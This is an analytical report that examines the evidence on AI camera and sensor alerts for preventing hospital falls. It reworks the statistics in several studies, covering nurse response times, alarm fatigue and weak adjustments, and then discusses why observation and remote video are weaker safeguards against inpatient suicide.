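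No study seems to have measured whether nurses respond more slowly as alerts from an AI camera system accumulate. None of the outcomes that Harerimana and Mchunu list for their 25 studies covers this. Haines and colleagues planned to analyse response times for all kinds of fall alarm, but too few studies reported them. A hospital could get much of this information from its own records by comparing responses in the first month with those in the sixth, and responses after busy hours with those after quiet ones.

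Alarm fatigue probably develops partly because a nurse who ignores an alert rarely sees any harm come of it. If ignoring an alert raised the chance of a fall from 1 in 2,800 to 3 in 2,800, a nurse could ignore 100 alerts and still have about a 90% chance that nobody fell. From her own experience, ignoring alerts would seem safe, but a hospital with 50 such wards would have many more falls if its nurses did the same.

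### Silencing alerts when staff are present

Alarms often sound while a nurse is already in the room, as 61 of 141 (43%) did in the Australian observations that Pu and colleagues cite. The Ocuvera and SMART systems hold back these alarms, so Ocuvera's 58% positive predictive value already includes this improvement.

The software can silence a necessary alert if it mistakes a visitor for a nurse. It can also do so when it correctly recognises a nurse, but she has her back turned while helping the patient in the next bed. If the software takes ten seconds to register that a nurse has left, the alert for a patient who gets up as she leaves comes ten seconds late. The software could reduce these misses by silencing alerts only when a staff member is within reach of the patient, but it would then interrupt nurses more often.

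### Having a technician screen the alerts

A monitor technician can look at the video after each alert and call the nurse only if the danger seems real. Suppose the technician on the 20-patient ward passes on 95% of the real alerts and rejects 80% of the false ones. Nurses would receive about 107 alerts a day instead of 170, and 87% of them would be real. But the technician would dismiss about five real exits a day, so the number missed would rise from two to seven.

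Screening also takes time. If the technician needs ten seconds to look at the video and reach the nurse, more than a third of the median 28-second warning is gone. The delay is longer when two alerts arrive together. At the rate in the example, a technician screening alerts for 200 patients would receive one about every 51 seconds.

Technicians can make up for some of this delay by speaking to the patient. On the American rehabilitation unit where an observer worked with AI, the observer called the nurse after at least three failed attempts to redirect the patient, according to Harerimana and Mchunu. That rule would spare nurses many visits, but a patient who ignores the first instruction could be standing before the third. Letting the observer call the nurse as soon as a patient's feet are on the floor would reduce that risk.

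### Adjusting the threshold for each patient

Some patients on a ward are likely to set off more alerts than others. On the Swiss ward, the median was six radar warnings per patient per day, but the highest daily count with either system was 124. Changing the settings for a few restless patients could remove more alerts than changing them for everyone else. The patients with the most alerts are not always the ones in most danger. Eichenbrenner and colleagues found that patients with better cognition set off more warnings, probably because they moved around more independently.

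Some hospital beds have built-in alarms with several sensitivity settings. Stephen and colleagues report that these beds seemed to produce fewer unnecessary alarms and quicker responses, but no randomised trial has compared them with ordinary pads. Staff also sometimes chose the wrong setting.

A correct setting can become dangerous when the patient's condition changes. For example, a man may sit safely on the edge of his bed every evening, so his nurse sets the software to alert her only when he stands, which removes a nightly false alarm. If he develops delirium two days later, the software still won't alert her until he is on his feet. Settings that expire at the end of each shift would prevent this, but nurses would have to re-enter them every shift.

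A hospital can also put fewer patients on alarms, as the Australian wards did. Stephen and colleagues cite an American study of 57 hospitals in which 36% of patients had an alarm, and alarm use depended more on the unit's custom than on the patient's risk factors. Hospitals may therefore be able to use fewer alarms, although they could then miss patients who need one. *Alarm with care* describes a planned trial on 30 American units that will test ways of coaching staff to use fewer fall alarms and will track falls and injuries.

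Hospitals can also make urgent alerts easier to recognise. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center notes that alerts sent to nurses' phones usually sound the same whether they come from a patient, a colleague or a machine. A distinct sound for bed exits would let nurses recognise which alerts cannot wait, though it would not reduce the number of alerts. Nurses might then pay less attention to the ordinary sound when it signals another danger, such as a patient having a seizure in bed.

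### The Joint Commission's 2026 requirement

The Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, has had a goal on alarm safety since 2014. The version in force since January 2026, published in *National Performance Goals* (2025), requires a hospital to identify its most important alarms, considering the risk to patients if nobody responds and whether an alarm adds needlessly to noise and fatigue. The hospital must also have written policies on suitable alarm settings, who may change or disable an alarm and when, how staff respond, and checking that each alarm works and that people can notice it.

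The requirement sets no limit on false alarms or response times, and it does not mention AI cameras. A hospital that counts bed-exit alerts among its most important alarms would have to decide who may raise a patient's alert threshold and when the software may silence its own alerts. A vendor's software update could also change how often the system alerts, even if no one at the hospital changes a setting. The hospital would need a contract that requires notice of such changes, and it would need to check the number of alerts and missed exits after each update.

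## Whether an AI alert brings help in time

The software sends an alert almost immediately after it detects something. In a performance test of the Korean AI-PAM system, the alert followed detection by 0.0114 seconds. A nurse then has to notice the alert, decide whether to respond, and walk to the room.

Danial and colleagues tested the SMART AI Patient Sitter on a six-bed stroke unit in Malaysia. Each alert appears at the observation counter with a blurred picture of the patient and a colour showing how urgent it is. The software recognises staff uniforms, so it can also record how long staff take to reach the bedside.

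### Comparing the warning with the response

Ocuvera's depth cameras gave a median warning of 28 seconds before an unattended bed exit. On the Malaysian unit, staff reached the bedside a median of 21 seconds after an alert. From these medians, it seems a typical nurse would arrive seven seconds before the patient left the bed.

However, these figures come from different systems in different hospitals. Brown Kramer and colleagues measured the warning time for patients who started lying down. The Malaysian system can raise its first alert when a patient sits up or tries to leave, which may give less warning. The response time may also be unusually short, because nurses on a six-bed unit never have far to walk and these nurses knew the system was timing them.

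The medians also don't show how late some responses were. The middle half of the Malaysian response times ran from 4 to 75 seconds, so about a quarter of responses took 75 seconds or longer. Interpolating between the published figures suggests that even if every patient gave exactly 28 seconds' warning, only about 55% of responses would have come in time.

Real warnings vary too, and whether help arrives in time depends on which response goes with which warning. The two invented wards below have the same five warnings and the same five response times, but they are paired differently.

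| Bed exit | Warning | Response on ward A | Response on ward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 seconds | 4 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 2 | 15 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 seconds |
| 3 | 28 seconds | 21 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 4 | 45 seconds | 60 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 5 | 90 seconds | 75 seconds | 12 seconds |

Both wards have a median warning of 28 seconds and a median response time of 21 seconds. Nurses arrive before the patient gets up four times out of five on ward A, but only two times out of five on ward B. This could happen on ward B if patients get up most quickly when nurses are busiest, for example when several people need the toilet at once. To know whether its alerts work, a hospital should therefore record, for each exit, whether someone arrived first.

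A nurse who is too late to prevent the exit may still prevent the fall. In LookDeep's 2026 study, ten patients left their beds and fell elsewhere in the room, a median of 18 seconds after getting up. Adding this to the 28-second warning gives 46 seconds, although medians do not strictly add. A little over 60% of the Malaysian responses would have been quick enough. But a patient whose legs give way beside the bed falls before those extra seconds pass. In the only fall of the Malaysian pilot, staff took 29 seconds to reach the patient.

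Ordinary alarms can also bring staff too late. *The role of the physical environment in stroke recovery* examined a year of fall records from two stroke units. On one unit, alarms alerted staff to 4 of the 22 falls, but all four patients had already fallen when staff arrived. Two other patients who fell were supposed to have alarms. One alarm failed to sound, and nobody could find the other afterwards. These records cannot show how often alarms work, because they leave out patients staff reached in time.

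### Where the 50.9% figure comes from

Harerimana and Mchunu cite two studies for their statement that, without dedicated observers, staff attended only 50.9% of alerts. The figure comes from just one of them, by Danial and colleagues, in which staff attended 732 of 1,439 alerts.

In the other study cited, *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* (Woltsche, Mullan and colleagues, 2022), nurses on three Australian wards watched high-risk patients at night with baby monitors that responded to movement and sound. The study did not use AI. The nurses recorded 1,654 visits prompted by the monitors over 494 patient-nights, but they did not log the alerts they left unanswered. One nurse complained that it was "difficult to monitor and get to patient when busy with another patient".

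Falls at night on the Australian wards dropped from 56 to 25 between two three-month periods. The largest drop, from 25 to 7, was on the ward where nurses were least likely to carry the monitor on their rounds (34.8%, compared with 85.4% and 92.9% on the other two). Nurses' responses to alerts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The Malaysian figure counts alerts that staff "responded to or verified", so it is not clear what happened to the rest. A nurse may have seen the patient settle again on the blurred picture and decided not to go. One restless patient may have set off several alerts that a single visit resolved. Or the nurses may have been too busy to come. The published results do not distinguish between these possibilities, which have very different implications for safety.

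The 21-second median presumably covers only alerts that staff attended, since the software stops timing when they arrive. If so, staff reached the bedside within 28 seconds for just over a quarter of all alerts (0.51 × 0.55 ≈ 28%).

Danial and colleagues nonetheless report that falls decreased by 83%, from six in 2023 to one in 2024. This comparison is invalid because the six falls were among all the unit's patients, while the one fall was among the study's 30 participants, out of 737 patients admitted in 2024. If the unit admitted about as many patients in 2023, 30 average patients would have had about 0.24 falls at that year's rate. One fall is more than that, but most of the participants were at high risk, and one fall is too few to estimate a rate from.

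Danial and colleagues also argue that early detection must have helped, because falls decreased even though staff attended only half the alerts. But an alert that nobody acts on can't prevent a fall. A more likely explanation for the low number of falls is that there were few patients and most people who get up alone do so safely.

### Alerts after the fall on a Korean cancer ward

Lee and colleagues compared patients on a Korean cancer ward before and after the hospital installed AI-PAM. They compared admissions from 2020 and 2021 with those from 2023 and 2024, and left out 2022, when staff were getting used to the system. After matching patients by age, sex, number of diagnoses and length of stay, they had 3,002 admissions in each group.

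Patients fell 20 times without the system (1.286 falls per 1,000 patient-days) and 17 times with it (1.017). The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 1.62, so the result is consistent with a large benefit, no effect or some harm. The study was so small that even a drop from 20 falls to 10 would probably not have been statistically significant.

After Lee and colleagues adjusted for body mass index and Morse score, the odds ratio rose to 1.48 (0.65 to 3.60). The later patients had higher Morse scores, so adjusting for risk should have made the system look better. Missing data probably explain why it instead appeared to make falls more likely. The adjusted analysis left out 1,334 admissions with no Morse score, which included 13 of the 37 falls. Most of those 13 falls were probably from the earlier period, so removing them made that period look safer than it was.

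The lack of a clear benefit is unsurprising, because AI-PAM mainly alerts nurses to patients who are already on the floor. The ward also generally did not admit patients with substantial cognitive impairment or limited mobility, who would probably have benefited most from an earlier warning.

An alert after a fall can still be useful. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* reports that people with dementia are the least likely to call for help when they cannot get up, and that lying on the floor for a long time causes further complications. Lee and colleagues had no data on response times, so they could not tell whether the Korean patients got help sooner. Six of the 17 falls with the system caused an injury, compared with four of the 20 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

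### The 79% reduction in Bergamo

Gervasi and colleagues studied 362 patients over three months at an Italian hospital that had Verso Vision cameras above 20 beds. They compared patients with and without cameras during the same period. Patients with cameras had 5 falls (2.84 per 1,000 patient-days), and those without had 15 (6.65 per 1,000). The rate was 57% lower with the cameras, but the confidence interval for the rate ratio ran from 0.12 to 1.24, so chance could explain the difference.

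The 79% reduction appears only after statistical adjustment. Some adjustment is reasonable, because 46.9% of the monitored group had a high fall-risk score, compared with 17.9% of the others. But the model estimated ten effects, including those of age, sex and reason for admission, from 20 falls. Statisticians often recommend about ten events (here, falls) for each effect. With only two, coincidences can easily look like causes. The model also estimated that patients with psychiatric abnormalities had 62% fewer falls than others, which is hard to believe.

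The adjusted result also looks far more precise than it should. Its confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.38. With only 5 falls in one group and 15 in the other, the interval should hardly be narrower than about 0.08 to 0.58, even if the adjustment added no uncertainty. The likely cause is a correction that Gervasi and colleagues applied to the standard errors. This correction is meant to widen them when the data vary more than expected, but it can shrink them when nearly every patient has zero falls.

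If the 79% figure were right, the monitored patients would have had about 24 falls without the cameras, and nurses would have prevented 19 of them. Nurses reached five patients too late to prevent a fall, although Gervasi and colleagues write that nurses always arrived promptly after a warning and so prevented falls. Many of the patients nurses did reach in time might have been fine without help.

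### An observer aided by AI

Tyransky and colleagues (2025) reported 59% fewer falls on a 53-bed American rehabilitation and brain injury unit. According to Lee and colleagues, the system's software showed a remote observer when a patient's centre of gravity was shifting, and the observer then decided what to do. This avoids part of the delay, because the observer can start talking to the patient within seconds, while a nurse is still on the way.

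The hospital also used about 90% fewer sitter hours. But this was a before-and-after project on one unit, with no comparison group. According to Harerimana and Mchunu, it introduced a "Virtual Nurse" as well as the AI. The software needed four weeks of calibration. Some programmes with remote observers and no AI have reported drops of a quarter to a third, so it is unclear how much the software added. A test of that would need to compare the same kind of observer with and without the AI cues.

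### Mobile and fixed cameras in 15 small hospitals

Jones and colleagues (2021) tested Ocuvera's system in 15 small rural American hospitals. Harerimana and Mchunu report that unattended bed exits fell by 89% at hospitals with mobile cameras and rose by 649% at those with fixed ones. Brown Kramer and colleagues report that, in the same work, these exits fell from 0.84 to 0.09 a day at nine hospitals and rose from 0.43 to 3.18 a day at five. They put the increase at 639%, which matches the daily rates.

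The opposite results probably reflect how nurses used the cameras. Staff could move a mobile camera to whoever needed it most, but a fixed camera covered only one room, and hospitals sometimes ended up using it for lower-risk patients. Jones and colleagues attribute the increase to cameras that recorded these patients getting up safely. Nurses at the nine hospitals seem to have gone to the patient when an alert came, while nurses at the other five seem to have watched the patient get up on video.

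However, low-risk patients can hardly account for the whole increase. At the five hospitals where exits rose, 89% of the patients were at high risk of falling. If high-risk patients had kept getting up alone 0.43 times a day, the other 11% would each have had to do so about 25 times a day for the average to reach 3.18. Nurses were therefore probably letting some high-risk patients get up alone while watching them. That could be good care, since patients lose strength if they stay in bed, but it makes the number of unattended exits a poor measure of safety.

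The 89% drop is also surprisingly large for a system with a median warning of 28 seconds. Nurses who took as long to respond as the Malaysian nurses would have arrived too late for many of those exits. In small hospitals, the nurses may have been closer, or they may have started visiting monitored patients before any alert.

The results for falls are less clear. In the 13 hospitals with complete data, unassisted falls dropped from 26 to 11. This was a 54% drop in the rate per 1,000 admissions, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.214). Falls with injury dropped from 10 to 2, which was statistically significant (p = 0.025). There were nine assisted falls in each period.

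These counts appear to include everyone admitted, but only 130 of the 3,618 patients in the second period took part in the study. At the earlier rate, the hospitals would have had about 24 unassisted falls in that period, 13 more than they did. If the cameras prevented all 13, then one in ten of the monitored patients would have had an unassisted fall without them, about 15 times the hospitals' average. These patients were at high risk, but some of the improvement probably had other causes. If the counts include only study patients, unassisted falls went from 26 among 193 patients to 11 among 130, a 37% drop in the rate.

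Brown Kramer and colleagues also describe a 36-bed ward where falls related to bed exits dropped from 15 in the year before Ocuvera's alerts began to 3 in the year after. Chance alone probably doesn't explain a drop that large, but the ward had no comparison group and may have made other changes.

### Why the results disagree

On the Swiss delirium ward that Eichenbrenner and colleagues studied, there were 11.5 falls related to bed exits per 1,000 patient-days with the AI radar and 22.6 with the pressure mat. The study compared two kinds of alarm, so it does not show how much either helps compared with having no alarm.

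| Study | Earliest sign that triggers an alert | Who answers first | Change in falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Squatting, bending or being on the floor | Ward nurse | Down 21%, not significant |
| Gervasi and colleagues | Legs leaving the bed | Ward nurse | Down 57%, not significant; 79% after adjustment |
| Jones and colleagues | Movement before an exit | Ward nurse | Unassisted falls down 54%, not significant |
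| Eichenbrenner and colleagues | Movement typical of a bed exit | Ward nurse | Bed-exit falls 49% lower than with a mat |
| Tyransky and colleagues | Shift in centre of gravity | Remote observer | Down 59% |

The system whose alerts came latest had the smallest effect, as one would expect if early warning matters. But the Korean patients were also at lower risk, and the studies differed in many other ways. The results also conflict less than they seem to from the percentages alone, because the Korean confidence interval includes a 54% reduction, though not a 79% one.

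The studies also counted different kinds of falls. *Nurses’ Experience Implementing an Automated Video Monitoring System*, another study of Ocuvera's software, counted only unassisted falls from bed. Harerimana and Mchunu report that these falls dropped by 42%, from 1.71 to 1.0 per 1,000 patient-days. Brown Kramer and colleagues cite research in which 45% of hospital falls started from the bed. If that share applied here and the system prevented no other falls, total falls would drop by about 19%.

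A hospital's total number of falls includes many that bed monitoring cannot prevent. On the Swiss ward, 20 of the 49 falls (41%) happened outside the area that the mats or radar covered, including five in bathrooms, five in the corridor and four in the dining area. Lee and colleagues left out falls outside the patient's room, so their results exclude many falls that their system could not detect.

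Veeva's registry entry, *predictive analytics and computer visualization enhances patient safety to prevent falls*, describes a trial on three medical units at Massachusetts General Hospital. One unit was to add alerts from an algorithm that uses the patient's record, another a computerised camera system, and the third both. The trial finished in September 2025, according to Syfrah, another registry site. With only one unit for each approach, it will be hard to tell whether any difference in falls comes from the technology or from the unit.

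### Emory's expansion

American hospitals are already installing these systems widely. Emory Healthcare (2025), a health system in Georgia, announced that it would put laser-based distance sensors from VirtuSense in eight inpatient units that year. It said the units had 1,000 beds, an implausible average of 125 each. Expansion in 2026 would depend on the first results.

Emory then extended the system from a pilot unit to five more hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026). The trade publication reports fewer falls and fewer falls with injury on the pilot unit, but gives no numbers. It also notes that the project's design cannot separate the effect of the sensors from that of the new workflow around them. Hospitals also sometimes expand a system after a pilot whose good results were due to chance.

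VirtuSense's founder, Deepak Gaddipati, estimated that the sensor can detect signs 30 to 60 seconds before some patients get up. That would be more warning than Ocuvera's median, but it is a vendor's estimate for only some patients. The device also tells the patient that help is coming, which might persuade a few to wait. Health Data Management points out that a hospital still has to decide who receives each alert and what happens when several patients need help at once.

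### Multiplying the steps

A series of steps that each work reasonably well can still prevent few falls. Suppose 1,000 bed exits on a ward would each end in a fall unless somebody came in time.

| Step | Share that succeeds | Exits remaining, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a camera | 25% | 250 |
| The software detects the exit | 98% | 245 |
| Staff attend the alert | 51% | 125 |
| They arrive in time | 60% | 75 |

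The system prevents about 7.5% of the ward's falls, or 30% of those among patients with cameras. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the inputs come from different studies. The coverage is the upper estimate for high-risk patients in one American emergency department, the detection rate is from Ocuvera's cameras, and the share of alerts attended is from the Malaysian stroke unit. The 60% is an assumption, though close to what the Malaysian response times would allow.

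Multiplying the shares also assumes that success at one step does not affect the next. Hospitals give cameras to the patients most likely to fall, so 25% coverage could include much more than 25% of falls. Nurses may also attend the most urgent alerts first, and both would make the true result better than 7.5%. It would be worse if dangerous exits tend to happen when nurses are busy, or if some patients fall even with a nurse beside them.

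In this example, improving the software until it detected perfectly would prevent only one or two more falls per 1,000. If staff always arrived in time for the alerts they attended, the number prevented would rise from 75 to about 125. If they attended every alert but still arrived in time for only 60%, it would rise to about 147. Cameras for every patient would raise it to 300, provided that staff kept attending 51% of the alerts.

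Nurses might attend a smaller share of alerts, because four times as many cameras would produce up to four times as many alerts. If nurses attended only 30% of them, the system would prevent about 176 falls, still more than twice the original 75. But patients who already had cameras would be less safe, because the system would prevent 18% of their falls instead of 30%.

To match the 79% reduction in Bergamo with the same detection rate, nurses would have to reach about 81% of the dangerous exits in time, which they could do by attending 90% of the alerts and arriving in time for 90% of those. A well-staffed ward with 20 monitored beds might manage that, but the Malaysian nurses, with only six beds to look after, attended about half of theirs.

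## Why suicide risk is harder to watch for than falls

A confused patient who climbs out of bed usually doesn't try to hide it, so a sitter, a technician or a camera has a fair chance of detecting it in time. A patient who intends to harm themselves may hide the intention, wait until nobody is looking, or go somewhere out of view. Hospitals use sitters, remote video and regular checks for both risks, but success in preventing falls is weak evidence that the same methods prevent suicide.

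### What an observer can notice

HSSIB's *Patients at risk of self-harm*, a report by England's health safety investigators, describes the case of Emily-May, who was 18 and recovering in a high dependency unit from surgery after harming herself. Her mental health hospital judged her risk to be high and sent one member of staff to observe her, then two. Their instructions were to keep her face and hands in view, and one of them asked her to move a blanket away from her face. She later harmed herself again while two staff were observing her. About 20 months afterwards, she told the investigators she was "now thriving".

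Bed-exit software works because a fall from bed begins with a movement that the software can recognise, but self-harm has no equivalent. Staff and advisers told HSSIB that nobody can reliably predict when a patient will self-harm. Most patients who pull up a blanket are cold, so software that alerted staff whenever someone did this or went to the bathroom would be wrong almost every time.

Asking patients whether they are suicidal does not reliably identify those at risk. *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* (Chammas, Januel and Bouaziz, 2022) describes a study of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital. At their last interview, 77% had denied having suicidal thoughts. Some were probably concealing them, while others may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later. The study included only patients who died, so it does not show that most suicidal patients deny having such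 thoughts. Patients who admitted to them may have received closer care and survived.

Clinicians' own judgements have a similar problem. NCISH's *Annual report 2026* (2026), from the UK's national inquiry into suicides by mental health patients, reports that clinicians had considered the immediate risk low or absent at the last contact in 81% of cases. Most of the patients it covers die outside hospital. In another study that Chammas and colleagues cite, 72% of the patients who died were under minimal monitoring because staff thought they were at little or no risk.

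Labelling patients "high risk" does not solve this either. According to Chammas and colleagues, only 1.4% of hospital patients with that label die by suicide, so staff would have to watch about 70 of them to include one who would die. The equivalent figure for falls, using the Morse Fall Scale, is only slightly higher, at about 2%. But a patient at high risk of falling may do something visibly risky several times a day, which gives the observer many chances to step in, while a patient at risk of suicide may give the observer none.

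### How rarely it happens

NCISH counted 953 suicides by mental health inpatients in the UK and Jersey from 2013 to 2023, or 5.7 for every 10,000 admissions. Of these patients, 41% died on the ward, or about one for every 4,300 admissions. At that rate, a psychiatric ward that admits 300 patients a year would have a suicide on the ward about every 14 years, whereas a full 30-bed general ward has a fall about every 12 days.

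Attempts are more common than deaths, but serious attempts are still rare. *Suicide and attempted suicide within inpatient psychiatric units* (2026) analyses 143 serious events in 50 Pennsylvania facilities over ten years, an average of one per facility every three and a half years. Self-harm in general is much more frequent. Around 10 to 20% of adolescent inpatients harm themselves during their stay, according to *Interventions to reduce self-harm on in-patient wards*.

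Because suicide attempts in hospital are so rare, an observer may spend a whole career without seeing one, and so never find out whether they would have recognised it. Software would be hard to train for the same reason. Ocuvera trained its bed-exit software on 200,000 hours of video containing thousands of exits, but no hospital has thousands of recordings of suicide attempts.

Most of the deaths also happen outside the view of any ward camera. In the UK figures, 49% of the inpatients who died had left the ward with staff agreement, and 9% had left without it or failed to return. Preventing every death on the ward would therefore have prevented at most 41% of inpatient suicides over the period, though the share on the ward rose from 36% in 2013–2016 to 47% in 2020–2023. In American data that Chammas and colleagues cite, more than 90% of suicides in hospital happened in private spaces such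 as bedrooms and bathrooms. Hospitals can put cameras in bedrooms but usually keep them out of bathrooms.

### Levels of observation

Psychiatric wards vary how closely they watch a patient. NICE defines several levels of observation, which HSSIB and *Against the stream* (Veale, 2019) describe as follows.

| Level | What staff do |
|---|---|
| General | Check on the patient once or twice a shift |
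| Low-level intermittent | Check once or twice an hour |
| High-level intermittent | Check two to four times an hour |
| Continuous | Keep the patient within eyesight or at arm's length of a nurse |
| Continuous, for the highest risk | Two or three staff keep the patient in sight, with at least one at arm's length |

Hospitals do not use consistent terms for continuous observation. HSSIB found staff calling it "enhanced", "close" or "constant" observation, or "specialling". American hospitals usually call it one-to-one observation.

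Intermittent checks leave the patient alone nearly all the time. A nurse who looks in for ten seconds four times an hour sees the patient for about 1% of that hour. Such checks can find a patient who has already fallen, and they let staff see how a patient's mood is changing. They are much weaker protection against an act that the patient can time. Staff can make their visits less predictable, but gaps will remain. In the study of 76 deaths, 42% of the patients were being checked every 15 minutes.

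Veale, a psychiatrist, argues that intermittent observation at night serves no purpose and deprives patients of sleep. With a camera, nobody would have to open the door, but a picture of a patient lying still in bed does not show whether they are safe. A nurse at the door may also be unable to tell.

### Deaths under observation

NCISH's *In-patient suicide under observation* (2015) examined 124 suicides between 2006 and 2012 by UK psychiatric inpatients whom staff were supposed to be observing. There were 18 deaths a year on average, and 91% of the patients were under intermittent observation. Half of the deaths occurred when a less experienced member of staff was responsible for the observation. The ward was busy in 35% of cases and short of staff in 24%, and its design was a problem in 27%. Deaths also tended to occur when staff had not followed procedures, including the required times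 between checks.

These percentages suggest what may have gone wrong, but they need to be compared with how common the same circumstances are during observation overall. If less experienced staff do half of all observation, we would expect half of the deaths to happen on their watch even if they were as good at it as anyone else. They may well do more than half. Staff told HSSIB that hospitals commonly give the job to healthcare support workers and temporary staff, and one complaint was that the least qualified people look after the most distressed patients. Similarly, 35% of deaths happening at busy times would be alarming if wards were busy 10% of the time, but not if they were busy 40% of the time.

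The 2015 NCISH investigation reports that 51% of suicides by patients under constant observation happened off the ward, but this figure looks like a mistake. If 91% of the 124 deaths were under intermittent observation, at most about 11 were under constant observation, and no fraction of 11 or fewer deaths rounds to 51%. The figure probably describes all 124 deaths, which would mean 63 happened off the ward. Either way, many patients died after getting away from the people observing them. General hospitals are especially easy to leave because their wards have many unsecured exits.

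Flynn, Nyathi and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide by mental health in-patients under observation*, analysed the deaths in England and Wales over the same seven years. They found 113, of which five happened under constant observation. These counts alone cannot show whether constant observation is far safer than intermittent checks, because that depends on how many patients were at each level. The table below counts the other 108 deaths as having happened under intermittent observation and uses three invented ratios of patients at the two levels.

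| Patients on intermittent checks for each one under constant observation | Death rate on intermittent checks, compared with constant observation |
|---|---|
| 5 | About 4 times as high |
| 20 | About the same |
| 50 | Less than half as high |

Even the true ratio would not show whether constant observation works. Staff choose it for the patients they are most worried about, so a death rate equal to that of other patients could mean that it works very well. The length of observation matters too, since patients observed for a month have more time to come to harm than those observed for a day. There is also no record of the deaths that observers prevented.

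*The prevalence of constant supportive observations* (Lambert, Chu and colleagues, 2018) reports that on the secure psychiatric wards of one English health trust, the rate of adverse incidents was higher when patients were under constant observation than when they were not. Observation might provoke some incidents, but a more likely explanation is that staff start it when a patient is already unwell. An observer in the room will also report incidents that nobody would otherwise have seen.

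HSSIB cites 142 suicides in England between 2011 and 2021 by mental health inpatients under enhanced observation, which includes constant observation. An NCISH representative told the investigators that these deaths did not prove that high levels of observation fail to prevent suicide, but did show that the current system was not working safely enough. The first claim is plainly right, while the second is a judgement about how many deaths are acceptable. In 2015 NCISH recommended that the health service treat any suicide under observation as a "never event", one that should not happen at all.

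### Tired observers and missing observers

NICE says nobody should observe a patient continuously for more than two hours. Staff told HSSIB that observers on mental health wards usually change every one to two hours. In a general hospital, the same person may observe a patient for a whole 12-hour shift. One staff member said they needed a colleague to take over about every 40 minutes at night so they could have a coffee or splash cold water on their face. Many sitters who watch for falls work equally long shifts, but a lapse may matter more with a patient at risk of suicide, who can notice it and act on it.

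HSSIB also heard that some healthcare providers wrongly believed continuous observation eliminated the risk. Staff and advisers said that, at best, it reduces the risk and lets someone call for help quickly. A hospital that relies too much on observation, even by a person rather than a camera, may neglect other precautions, such as removing hazards from the room or arranging psychiatric care.

Sometimes no one is observing the patient. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine audits how UK emergency departments care for patients who have harmed themselves. In 2025, departments appropriately observed 48.6% of patients at medium or high risk of harming themselves again or leaving, according to Nation.Cymru's *New data finds around half of high-risk mental health patients* (2026). That was up from 29.1% in 2023 and 42.8% in 2024, but the figure fell below 35% in early December, when departments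 were especially busy. RCEM (2026) reports that 115 departments submitted 19,372 cases to the audit.

Saying that half of these patients went unobserved slightly overstates the finding, because RCEM (2024) counts patients as observed only if their records contain good evidence of observation, interaction or care. A patient whose nurse sat with them but wrote nothing down would count as a failure. Busy nurses probably observe less and write less, so the December drop could reflect either. The audit also does not report how many of the unobserved patients came to harm. Still, even if poor records account for half of the shortfall, about a quarter of these patients did not get the observation they needed. Remote video is most attractive in this situation, because these patients may otherwise have nobody watching them.

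### Remote video in Boston

The main study of remote video for suicide risk is *Virtual monitoring of suicide risk in the general hospital and emergency department* (Kroll, Stanghellini and colleagues, 2019). It looked back at 39 patients whom Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had monitored by video between June 2017 and March 2018, and found that none had an adverse event.

According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Remotely Monitoring Suicidal Patients in Non-Behavioral Health Areas* (2021), the hospital's psychiatrists and nurses decided together who was suitable for remote monitoring and looked for patients unlikely to act on impulse. They excluded anyone with psychosis, anyone likely to run away, and anyone who had previously attempted suicide or harmed themselves in hospital. Of the 39 patients, 27 were on ordinary wards and 12 in the emergency department.

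A technician in a separate room watched up to ten patients, 6.2 on average. No more than three at a time were on video because of suicide risk, and most were there for other reasons. The technician could talk to a patient through a speaker or call the nurse. The technician could also set off an urgent alarm if the nurse did not answer, the patient's behaviour quickly got worse, or the camera lost sight of the patient.

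The hospital stopped video because of the patient's behaviour in 4 of the 38 cases with a recorded reason (10.5%, 95% confidence interval 2.9% to 24.8%). These patients did not respond to the technician's instructions or showed new signs of impulsiveness, and each got a sitter in the room instead. The technicians and nurses seem to have recognised the problem in time. But video proved unsuitable for these patients despite careful selection, so a hospital using it would need sitters available at short notice.

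Zero events in 39 patients is weak evidence of safety. The same calculation as for the five falls that Verso Vision detected gives the upper confidence limit:

(1 − p)³⁹ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/39) ≈ 9.0%

The study therefore cannot rule out an adverse event rate as high as one patient in 11. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, a hospital would need 367 patients in a row without an event, which would take nearly eight years at Boston's pace. An upper limit of 0.1% would require almost 3,700 patients.

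More fundamentally, a perfect record was likely whether or not the video helped. At the average death rate for UK psychiatric inpatients, we would expect about 0.02 deaths among 39 patients. Adverse events are more common because they include harm much less serious than death, but the study had no similar group without video to show how many to expect. Kroll and colleagues did report incidents among at-risk patients not on video, but Patient Safety Solutions rightly calls that comparison inappropriate, because the hospital had kept the riskiest patients off video.

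Kroll and colleagues conclude only that hospitals can feasibly monitor suicide risk by video if they carefully select patients for low impulsivity, which is a fair reading of their results. Patient Safety Solutions goes further, suggesting that video may be "useful, safe, and cost-effective" for a low-risk group. It might be, but some of those patients might have been equally safe with occasional checks, in which case the hospital would be comparing two precautions they didn't need.

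No larger study seems to have appeared since. The 2023 review *Information and communication technology-based interventions for suicide prevention implemented in clinical settings* lists the Boston study as observational research. It also lists a study in which psychiatric inpatients at two New Jersey medical centres said what they liked or disliked about wearing a monitor. Patients' opinions matter a great deal here, but they do not show whether monitoring keeps anyone safe.

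### The Joint Commission's rule

The Joint Commission generally does not accept video as a replacement for a person when a patient is at high risk of suicide. Its *Video Monitoring of Patients at High Risk for Suicide*, first published in 2019, applies to high-risk patients who have access to anything they could use to harm themselves. A qualified staff member must observe each of them one-to-one at all times and be able to intervene immediately. Video may only supplement this observation, because the person watching the screen is not close enough to act.

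Even when a technician sees the danger, a suicidal patient may be harder to delay than one who is about to fall. With falls, the technician can often gain time by talking, since a forgetful patient may lie back down when a voice reminds her to. A patient who intends to harm themselves may not want to cooperate, and the technician must then find a nurse who can get to the room. On the Malaysian stroke unit, which had only six beds, a quarter of responses to alerts took 75 seconds or longer. Better software would detect more, but it would not bring a nurse any closer to the patient.

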